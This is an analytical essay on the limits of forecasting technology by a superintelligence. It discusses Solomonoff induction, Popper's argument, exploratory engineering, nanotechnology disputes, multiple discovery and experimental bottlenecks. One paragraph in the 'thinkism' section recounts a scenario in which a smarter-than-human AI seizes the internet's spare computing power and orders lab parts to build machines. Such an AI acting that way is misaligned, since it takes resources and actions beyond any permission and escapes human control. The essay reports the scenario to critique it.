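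Chess is also a doubtful guide to forecasting because it involves no chance. All of a grandmaster's error is reducible, so we can't use the gap between grandmasters and perfect play to estimate how much of a forecaster's error is reducible. Some of Alexander's early readers objected that chess is unusually easy for AI to learn, since a program can play millions of games against itself. He replied that he was asking how close people come to the best possible play, regardless of how hard it is to build an AI that reaches it. This answers their objection but doesn't address the role of chance in forecasting.

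All three guesses also assume that another improvement is possible, which is the point in dispute. Alexander thinks it should be uncontroversial that the ceiling is at least slightly above the best humans, if only because even they sometimes have a bad day. His numbers show how much room there would be if the future resembled certain past episodes.

### How much chance a technology question contains

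Alexander's estimates group all geopolitical questions together, but he suspects that some involve much less chance than others. His example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who fully understood AI could tell whether larger models will keep getting better, and someone who fully understood economics could tell whether cheap AI labor will replace human workers or make them more valuable. He suggests that this question may be the opposite of a sports match, and that an ideal forecaster could know almost everything about the answer, apart from surprises such as an asteroid strike.

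This matters a great deal for technological foresight, because the laws of nature already determine the answers to many questions about inventions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, draws the same contrast between mathematics and world events. A mathematical problem involves no chance, so a perfect system would always be certain of the right answer, whereas market movements and the weather are partly random. Asking whether a proposed device can work is often more like solving a mathematical problem than forecasting next month's share prices.

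Suppose engineers propose 100 designs for a new battery, and 30 of them would work. Someone who knows only that proportion gives each design a 30% chance of working and scores 0.21. If known chemistry determines which designs work, an ideal reasoner would score 0, so the whole 0.21 is reducible. The football betting market in the 2010 study also scored about 0.21 on home wins, but nobody has shown how to score much lower on those matches.

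The argument has a gap, however, because a fact can be fixed without anyone being able to work it out. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the real odds were either 0% or 100%, and that further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Thinking harder about the old measurements would not have resolved it. Similarly, if a battery depends on a chemical reaction that nobody has measured and nobody could calculate from known physics, a superintelligence would need experiments to find out whether the battery would work.

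Alexander's example probably depends more on chance than he allows, because the number of people with jobs in 2050 will depend on future laws and elections. Of the five things a forecast can be about, his argument applies best to possibility and least to adoption and consequences.

Still, a firm answer about whether a technology is possible can settle some of the other questions too. A forecaster who knows that a device can't work also knows that it will never arrive and that no hospital will buy it. Learning that a device can work leaves those questions open. A superintelligence with an excellent grasp of physics might therefore be much better at ruling out technologies than at predicting which of the possible ones will succeed.

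### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

A mathematical theory describes how well a perfect reasoner could learn from data. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) imagines a source that produces an endless string of 0s and 1s, which might record whether it rained each day. Before each digit appears, a predictor states the probability that it will be a 1.

The ideal predictor treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousandth and a 20-bit program with about a millionth. After each digit appears, the predictor discards every program that would have printed something else. Its probability that the next digit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. Simple explanations therefore count for more, but complex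 ones remain candidates as long as they fit the data. The method also works when the source involves chance.

Solomonoff proved a limit on the predictor's total error:

E[(M₁ − μ₁)² + (M₂ − μ₂)² + (M₃ − μ₃)² + …] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

Here μ is the source, and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the true probabilities that the first digit, the second digit and so on will be a 1, given the digits before it. M₁, M₂ and so on are the ideal predictor's probabilities for the same digits. E means the average over all the strings the source might produce. K(μ) is the source's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. The natural logarithm of 2, ln 2, is about 0.693. The bound is approximate because K(μ) depends somewhat on the programming language.

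Each term in the sum is (q − p)², the reducible part of the Brier score for one prediction. The theorem therefore means that the ideal predictor's total reducible error is finite, even over infinitely many predictions. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total is at most about 35, so on average the predictor misjudges a probability by 0.5 or more at most about 140 times, however long the string goes on.

The proof starts from the predictor's initial weight on the true source, which is about 2 to the power −K(μ). The predictor therefore gives every string at least that fraction of the probability that the source gives it. Under the logarithmic score, its total expected loss can exceed that of someone who knows the source by at most K(μ) · ln 2. The squared gap between the two probabilities is at most half of the expected extra loss, which gives the formula.

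The result supports the idea that a much better mind could learn from much less data than people need. When the source involves no chance, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* puts the number of mistakes at roughly the complexity of the source. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, adds that no other reasonable choice of starting weights does essentially better, and that for most sources about this many mistakes are unavoidable. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones not only for the next digit but also for events many steps ahead.

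But the theorem limits only the reducible error. If the source is a fair coin, the ideal predictor soon learns to predict 0.5 and then scores 0.25 on every toss after that. As Hutter notes, a predictor could at most know the source's exact probabilities in advance, and even those don't reveal how the next toss will land.

Nobody can build the ideal predictor either. Some programs print the digits seen so far and then keep running without ever printing another, and there is no general way to tell which ones will do this, so the calculation can't be finished. In practice, Solomonoff advises finding as many heavily weighted explanations as possible in the time available. A superintelligence bound by physical law would have to do the same, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would come close to the ideal.

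The bound also becomes less useful as K(μ) grows, and nobody knows K(μ) for a national economy. Solomonoff describes a system that has answered many algebra questions with few mistakes and then suddenly faces questions about linguistics. Its errors rise because a source that covers both subjects takes much longer to describe. A new technology can bring a similar change of subject. Prior knowledge helps, since a predictor that starts with the right concepts can describe the source more briefly. A superintelligence that already knew physics and economic history would have less left to learn than the ideal predictor starting from nothing, but we can't calculate from the theorem how much less.

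### Patterns that nobody can write down

Smith's "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to grasp or explain, would be sources with a very large K(μ) but not necessarily much randomness. In Noahpinion he suggests that they may exist in physics as well as in society, and mentions plasma, turbulent air and certain unusual materials as candidates. If he is right, AI might learn to control these things reliably without anyone finding a simple equation for them. Some engineering problems that look hopelessly chaotic would then be solvable, and a forecaster who could use the pattern would know this before others.

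Small examples of such patterns already exist. Sotala cites a study by Kosinski and colleagues, who found that men who "like" a Facebook page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" are more likely to be heterosexual. A psychologist would be unlikely to guess this, but a program can combine thousands of such weak clues into a useful prediction about a person.

Smith thinks some industrial knowledge is just as hard to write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. By his account, nobody fully knows how the company does it, because each employee knows different tricks and may not be aware of all of them. Anyone predicting when a competitor will match these mirrors, and at what cost, therefore needs information that isn't in any library. Smith suggests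 that companies could record their workers with cameras and sensors and let AI look for the tricks. This AI would be gathering new evidence, so its success wouldn't show that human forecasters had reasoned badly about the evidence they had.

Solomonoff's bound also suggests that cloud laws would be hardest to use where data is scarce. A predictor may make many mistakes before it learns a source with a long description, so it may need a lot of data. Language models had an enormous amount of text to learn from, and experiments on plasma or turbulence can produce billions of measurements. The record of major inventions is tiny by comparison. A cloud law about how societies adopt new technologies could therefore exist but be impossible to learn, unless most of it also shows up in more plentiful data, such as records of what individual people and companies buy.

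## The view that future knowledge cannot be predicted in principle

Even an ideal learner needs data, and more data would help it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for a limit on forecasting that neither data nor intelligence could shift. He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. Marx was his main example of a historicist. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, follows the five-step summary that Popper gave in his preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

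1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody, therefore, can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. The aim of historicism is therefore mistaken.

Few people would dispute the first step. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing more food.

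The argument depends on the second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had understood what the internet was and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has only defined future knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet. A professor might tell his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The history of science makes it very likely that the future contains surprises, as the article accepts. But that is evidence from experience, and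 it doesn't show how many of the past surprises a better forecaster would have expected.

Popper didn't think he had ruled out all forecasting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will happen", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions, but societies aren't isolated or repetitive in this way. Most questions about when a technology will arrive and who will adopt it are unconditional. But a forecaster who gives a technology a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 doesn't claim to know that it will arrive or how it will work, so Popper's second step doesn't rule out her forecast.

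### Predicting one's own discoveries

Popper admitted that his short defense wasn't a proof. He said he had a longer proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results. He published an early version in 1950 and a full one in *The Open Universe* (1982).

A simple example is a machine that works on a problem from Monday to Friday and then prints the answer. To predict on Monday what it will print, the machine would have to finish the week's work that day or find a quicker method, and for some calculations no quicker method exists. If it succeeded, it would already have the answer on Monday and would have nothing left to discover on Friday.

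Another problem arises when a prediction can affect the event it predicts. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács imagines a predictor that knows every law of nature, has unlimited computing power and lives in a fully deterministic universe. It must predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon by pressing the matching button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb, so the predictor is always wrong, even though it knows exactly how the circuit works.

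Giving probabilities doesn't help the predictor. Let q be the probability it announces for blue, and suppose the circuit lights the red bulb if q is 0.5 or more and the blue bulb otherwise. If red lights, the predictor's Brier score is q², which is at least 0.25. If blue lights, its score is (1 − q)², which is more than 0.25. A predictor with perfect knowledge can therefore do no better than somebody who knows nothing and says 50%.

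Philosophers disagree about what this paradox proves. Rummens and Cuypers, whom Takács discusses, think it arises only if the predictor is part of the universe and the predicted system learns of the prediction and then acts against it. Takács thinks the deeper cause is that no agent can fully predict itself, and cites an argument by Victor Gijsbers that connects the paradox to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks it shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. Takács grants that a prediction about a completely independent agent can be correct, which is the important point for technological foresight.

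The circuit does resemble some forecasts about technology. If a company reads a published forecast that its rival will win a market, it may cut its prices and make the forecast fail. McDonough makes a similar point about Marx: capitalists could learn about the weaknesses of their system from his books and had a chance to fix them. A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast private, at least until she acts on it. The problem doesn't arise for questions about what is possible, since publishing a forecast about a battery doesn't change its chemistry.

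None of this stops one mind from foreseeing another's discoveries, either. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same one, which became famous as RSA. For four years, GCHQ could have described in full a discovery that academic researchers had yet to make, though it couldn't have told from the mathematics who would make it or when.

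Popper could reply that the method was already part of human knowledge in 1973, and that GCHQ had invented it rather than predicted it. That is fair, but the same would be true of a superintelligence that worked out in an afternoon what human scientists would otherwise learn over the next fifty years. It would know the content of their future discoveries, whether we call this invention or prediction.

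The argument does apply to a superintelligence that keeps doing research. If it makes most of the world's discoveries, the ones that matter most to the future will be its own, and it can't know their content in advance. It might then predict the next five years badly, even if it could predict the next fifty years of a world without it quite well.

### The wheel and other new concepts

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration of Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future. The University of Turku's *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science* (2023) quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that any discovery that consists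 in working out "a radically new concept cannot be predicted", because the forecaster would already need to have the concept.

But the forecaster in this story hasn't failed, because he now knows that wheels are possible and how to make one. If a superintelligence tried to predict the technology of 2100 and invented it in the process, that wouldn't show that it lacked foresight. It would still have to work out what people would do with the inventions. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as archaeologists can tell, never used them on carts.

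The University of Turku essay adds a second argument, similar to one by the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro. If a new theory implies a surprising fact, scientists may not have enough reason to believe the theory until someone observes the fact, so they can't confidently predict it beforehand. Once the fact has been observed, they have enough reason to believe the theory, but it is too late to predict the fact. This argument works only if the surprising fact is the main evidence for the theory. If other evidence already supports the theory, scientists can predict facts that nobody has seen, as astronomers did when they used Newton's laws to work out where to look for Neptune.

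The University of Turku's *The Hard Problem of Future of Science* uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as its example. Anyone predicting the exact theory in 1901 would have needed its equations. But by then mathematicians had the geometry that Einstein later used, astronomers had known for four decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and careful experiments had found that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate. Einstein finished the theory in 1915 with little further help from experiments. A much better mind might have found it in 1901. If so, people's ignorance of general relativity that year was reducible error, even though no one alive then could have reduced it.

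Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, makes the more modest claim that people can predict that scientists will make a certain discovery, but not what it will be like in detail. The more detailed a forecast is, the less certain it can be, just as one can be surer that a tree is between 15 and 35 feet tall than that it is between 20 and 30. He also thinks that people may lack the ideas that later scientists use every day. Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics without first learning modern science from the beginning. But a superintelligence could develop some of the ideas that people lack, unless it needed observations that nobody had made.

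Rescher cites the Nobel laureate physicist Robert Millikan as evidence that even the best scientists forecast badly. The chemist Frederick Soddy had speculated about atomic bombs in his book *Science and Life* (1920), and Millikan replied that there was probably no appreciable amount of atomic energy to tap. But Soddy was right, 25 years before Hiroshima. He foresaw the bomb without knowing how it would work, since scientists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938. It was hard for everybody else to know which expert to believe, and a superintelligence might have judged that better.

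The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations and "prophecy" for claims about what nobody can yet know. In his view, people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they couldn't have given sensible probabilities for twentieth-century events that depended on these inventions. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* reports a similar example from Rescher, that the ancient Romans could make no predictions about the effects of computers.

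Deutsch's point applies to any list of possibilities that a forecaster draws up. If the list leaves something out, adjusting the probabilities on it won't add the missing item. A careful forecaster can set aside some probability for things she hasn't thought of, but she can't say what would follow from them. Deutsch also thinks that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand, and that a superintelligence would therefore differ from us mainly in speed and memory. Even so, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster would have an important advantage in forecasting, because it could think of many possibilities before people did and leave far fewer off its list.

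Many useful forecasts don't require knowing the content of a discovery. Mises Wire points out that some people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to build it. A forecaster can estimate how many lives a malaria vaccine would save if it worked well and cost a dollar, without knowing what is in it. Governments pay for fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion power will be commercially useful, because they expect to find out from the experiments. Forecasters can also estimate dates and costs from past trends, and only the historical record can show how well this works.

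A technology's effects are harder to forecast when it changes what people want or how they see themselves. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, argues that many human events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves is part of what happens. This would make it hard to predict how people will live with a new technology, even for someone who knew exactly how it worked.

### Exploratory engineering

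In *Predicting the Future*, Rescher is more optimistic about engineering than about science, and he groups engineering with medicine and meteorology as fields where much successful prediction is possible. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had made a similar distinction in chapter 3 of *Engines of Creation* (1986). He accepted that nobody can predict the content of new scientific knowledge, but he thought predicting future technology was merely difficult, because engineers can design a machine using the science they already have.

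Drexler later called this exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physical law what devices are possible, without claiming when or whether anyone will build them. An engineer picks a task, such as leaving the Earth, and looks for at least one design that known laws allow. Where she is unsure of a number, she assumes a pessimistic value and checks that the design still works. She doesn't have to find the best design, predict which one people will choose, or know how to make every part with the tools of her own time.

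Spaceflight is the great success of this method. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for how fast a rocket can go:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket has to reach about 11.2 kilometers per second to escape the Earth. Tsiolkovsky suggested burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which in a modern engine gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometers per second. The starting mass must then be e^(11.2/4.5), or about 12, times the final mass. Air resistance and gravity during the climb raise the true figure, but dropping empty fuel tanks on the way up makes it manageable, so nobody had to discover a new law of physics.

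In 1926, Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that a trip to the Moon was impossible. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke quotes him in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Bickerton calculated that a gram of material needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, releases less than 1,500. Both figures were about right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves it behind, so many grams of fuel can lift one gram of cargo. Bickerton's mistake was entirely reducible error, since Tsiolkovsky had published the right calculation 23 years earlier.

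Tsiolkovsky's equation couldn't be used to predict when anyone would fly to space or who would pay for it. The first satellite went up 54 years later, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted rockets to carry nuclear weapons. Spaceflight shows that someone can foresee what is possible long before it happens. It doesn't show how often such reasoning succeeds, because people remember Tsiolkovsky for having been right. Exploratory engineers are also hard to prove wrong, because a device may be possible even if nobody ever builds it.

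### Molecular nanotechnology

This difficulty is clearest in Drexler's own case. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he described factories whose working parts would be a few millionths of a millimeter across. Mechanical arms would press reactive molecules against a product at exactly the right places, adding a few atoms at a time. He calculated that a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram could make about its own weight in products every hour.

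One obvious worry is that heat makes small things shake, so an arm might put a molecule in the wrong place. Drexler treated the arm as a spring and used a standard formula for the typical size of the error:

σ = √(kT / s)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per meter, the error σ is about 0.02 nanometers, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighboring carbon atoms in diamond. If the arm is only a quarter as stiff, the error only doubles. Because the conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the stiffness exactly, this is a good example of exploratory engineering.

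Other objections are harder to settle by calculation. In *Scientific American* in 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that the tiny robotic arms Drexler proposed for building with molecules would be too fat to fit into the space where they had to work, and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed grabbing single atoms with fingers. His arms would carry reactive molecules to chosen places, and he noted that ribosomes in living cells already build proteins to order. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can make only certain kinds of material, so they are not evidence that dry factories could build with diamond.

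The physicist Richard Jones raised further problems in *Soft Machines* (2004) and later articles. The surfaces of very small diamond parts might rearrange themselves, and friction between fast-moving parts might produce too much heat. He thought living cells, whose soft machinery uses the constant shaking, were a better model for nanotechnology than tiny versions of ordinary factories.

A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the dispute in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions Drexler's factories could perform, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It didn't declare the factories impossible, and it called for experiments. There has been some progress since *Nanosystems*. In 2003 researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone.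 In 2013 chemists led by David Leigh in Manchester built a molecular machine that picked up amino acids in a set order and joined them together. But nobody has built anything close to a desktop molecular factory.

That is weak evidence against Drexler, who said only that such factories were possible. But it shows that experts can disagree for more than thirty years about a detailed argument from known physics. The equations of quantum mechanics describe how the atoms in these machines would behave, so a superintelligence could settle much of the dispute without an experiment if it could do the calculations.

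### Inventions that several people make at once

Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries are less unpredictable than Popper's argument makes them sound. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once a culture has enough able people and the necessary parts, such as steam engines and boats for the steamboat.

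The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries with only one author are the exceptions that need explaining. He thought that other scientists had often been working on the same idea but gave up when they saw it published. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, most of which involved two discoverers.

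If Ogburn, Thomas and Merton are right, existing knowledge partly determines what people will discover next. A forecaster who understood that knowledge better than anyone else could see which discoveries were within reach, and might be able to make them herself.

Ogburn and Thomas listed only discoveries made by more than one person, so their list can't show how common such discoveries are. It is also often unclear whether two people made the same discovery. They counted the steamboat as a single invention with five claimants, including the Marquis de Jouffroy, whose boat ran in 1783, and Robert Fulton, whose famous one ran in 1807. The boats were quite different, and Fulton had more than twenty years to learn from earlier attempts. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that such lists count a whole class of inventions as one.

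The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that multiple discoveries might also be partly a matter of luck. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples will end up with several hands on them, even though none is special. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, which gives numbers much like Merton's.

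| People who made the same discovery | Merton's cases | Expected in Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

Price chose 1,000 apples for convenience, so the close match in the totals means little. The proportions matter more, and they fit well except in the last two rows, where a few discoveries had more discoverers than chance would predict. In the model, nobody touches 368 of the apples. An invention can therefore be feasible and still go unmade for a time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was inevitable.

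But the model also assumes that the apples are already ripe. Which apples are ripe depends on the state of knowledge, and luck only affects who picks each one and when. Suppose another 1,000 people reach for the same 1,000 apples each year. An apple still on the tree has about a 63% chance of being picked within a year and a 95% chance within three. A forecaster who could recognize the ripe apples could give good odds on each of them, though not an exact date. She would know less about the apples that ripen only after someone has picked the first ones, which include most of the technology of the distant future.

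## The view that new technology depends on experiments more than on thought

A forecaster may be able to learn which discoveries are within reach only by trying them. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, thinks this is true of many of the hardest problems in science. He calls the opposite belief, that enough intelligence could solve them by thought alone, "thinkism". He introduced the word in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his website, The Technium.

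Kelly was replying to people who expected AI to transform the world almost overnight. In one of their scenarios, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how to design artificial proteins, and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later it receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears. He thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary facts aren't there. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks.

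He says the same of particle physics. Even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new". This overstates a good point. Physicists needed the collider to learn which of their ideas were correct, but they had already reached a new and correct idea by thought alone. In 1964 they predicted the Higgs boson from theory, and experimenters found it at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012. Many physicists also expected the collider to find a family of particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry, but so far it has found none.

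Clifford Sosin makes the more general point that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he writes that even a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts". He is right about observations, but this matters less for foresight than it seems to, because a conclusion drawn from old facts can be as useful as a new fact. For example, Tsiolkovsky made no new measurements when he worked out that a rocket could leave the Earth.

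### What an experiment adds to a forecast

An experiment is worth doing if its result could change a decision. Suppose a company is considering a factory to make a new battery material, and its engineers give the material a 30% chance of working at full scale. The company gains $100 million if the material works and loses $60 million if it doesn't. Building now would lose $12 million on average (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12), so the company shouldn't build.

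Suppose the company can run a pilot test first. A material that works at full scale passes the test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 20% of the time. The chance of a pass is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. After a pass, the chance that the material works rises to 0.27/0.41, or about 66%, so the company builds. After a fail, it drops to about 5%, so the company doesn't build. The expected result of testing first is 0.27 × 100 − 0.14 × 60 = $18.6 million, compared with zero for not building. The difference is called the value of information, which is how much making an observation first improves the expected result of a decision. A perfect test would be worth $30 million.

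A more intelligent analyst might learn more from the same pilot test. If she could interpret its measurements well enough to approve 99% of the good materials and only 2% of the bad ones, the test would be worth $28.9 million. But she might also not need the test. If she could work out from known chemistry that the material had a 99% chance of working, even a fail on the original test would lower her estimate only to about 93%. She would build either way, so the test would be worth nothing. Kelly and Sosin doubt that anyone could reach such confidence by reasoning about cells, new materials or economies.

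### Twenty tests or four

Research usually involves searching through many candidates. Arena Magazine's 2025 essay *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* argues that there is no reason to expect a powerful AI to simply know the recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, and that it would have to search for one as people do.

Suppose each candidate material has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. A laboratory will need an average of 1/0.05 = 20 tests to find one that works. If better judgment about what to test raises the chance to 25%, the average falls to 4 tests. If each test takes a year and the laboratory runs one at a time, the average search shrinks from 20 years to 4. Even with perfect judgment, the laboratory would still need one year-long test, unless the researchers were sure enough of the result to skip it.

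Running tests side by side also saves time. If twenty laboratories each test a candidate with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in the first year is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the average wait is about 1.6 years. Four laboratories testing candidates with a 25% chance would wait about 1.5 years. Better judgment can therefore replace sixteen laboratories in this example, but neither better judgment nor more laboratories can reduce the wait below the year that each test takes.

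Better judgment also makes the date of the discovery easier to predict. With one laboratory, about one search in twenty lasts 59 years or more if each candidate has a 5% chance of working, but only 11 years or more if each has a 25% chance. If a superintelligence chose the tests, anyone who knew how well it chose could give a much narrower range of dates.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and the one Kelly attacks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks what would still limit this "country of geniuses in a datacenter". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks extra intelligence can likewise be of limited use when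 something else is in short supply. He calls the benefit of adding a little more intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence".

Amodei lists five things that could limit progress when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machinery take time to respond. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and a refusal to let researchers harm anyone. The fifth is physical law. For example, nothing travels faster than light, and a computer chip can hold only so many transistors.

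He expects some of these limits to loosen with time. An AI that lacks data could help design a better instrument to collect it, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He guesses that AI could make the important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10. These two views are consistent if experiments impose a fixed delay, even though 1,000 years in 10 averages 100 a year. A chain of experiments in which each depends on the last might take several years however clever the researchers are, but that delay doesn't limit how many chains they can run at once.

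Amodei argues that thought is scarce in biology. His main evidence is that a few researchers make many of the biggest discoveries and could often have made them earlier. He cites CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. By his account, biologists had known of the natural system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

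The history of CRISPR fits his argument only in part. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported a strange repeated pattern in a bacterium's DNA but didn't know what it was for. In 2005 several groups, mostly by comparing sequences on computers, noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. It took an experiment in 2007 to show that these stretches protect bacteria from viruses, and more experiments to find out which molecules do the cutting. A better mind might have spotted the match with viruses sooner, once enough viral sequences were on record, but it couldn't have worked out the rest of the mechanism from the 1987 data.

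Amodei's AI is also weaker than a superintelligence as usually defined, so his figures aren't an upper limit. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) says that people who expect superintelligence within a few years predict a century of technological progress in a decade. Amodei expects about the same in biology, even though he stresses the need for experiments. Someone can therefore agree with Kelly that AI will have to run experiments without expecting progress to be slow.

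### What intelligence can hurry and what it can't

A superintelligence could improve research without making any single experiment faster. It could choose better experiments, learn more from each, direct many at once, and use simulations to discard bad candidates before anyone tests them. Amodei mentions most of these, and researchers have measured some cases in which computer predictions replaced laboratory work.

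Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Sosin similarly says, in the essay that Sébastien summarizes, that the smallest thing that can perfectly simulate the universe is the universe. But a useful simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Astronomers can quickly calculate an eclipse centuries ahead because they leave out nearly everything about the Moon except its size, mass and motion. Kelly's objection matters when nobody knows what is safe to leave out, as is often true of a living cell. Researchers then have to check the simulation against real cells, and those checks can go no faster than the cells do.

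Ageing is the hardest case, because nobody can directly observe that a drug lets people live to 150 until some of them have reached that age. Amodei thinks AI could help to double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but he admits in a footnote that we might not know by then that it had. He suggests looking for a measurable sign of ageing, such as a substance in the blood, that would show within months whether a drug was working.

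Such signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, patients who took two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those who took a placebo. A sign that predicts death in untreated people may stop predicting it once a drug changes that sign. A superintelligence that understood the body much better might choose more reliable signs, but people would want to check its first choices against actual deaths.

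Amodei argues, though, that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, he notes, and were approved in nine months. An AI that designed much better drugs would shorten many trials without any change in the rules, but it couldn't shorten the wait for side effects that appear only after ten years.

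Society also limits how fast anyone may experiment on people. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the chess program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which a better system collected better data. AlphaZero became superhuman within hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades, because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time. They expect the same problem wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organizations, from drug testing to economic policy. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow such experiments to grow rapidly for the sake of AI.

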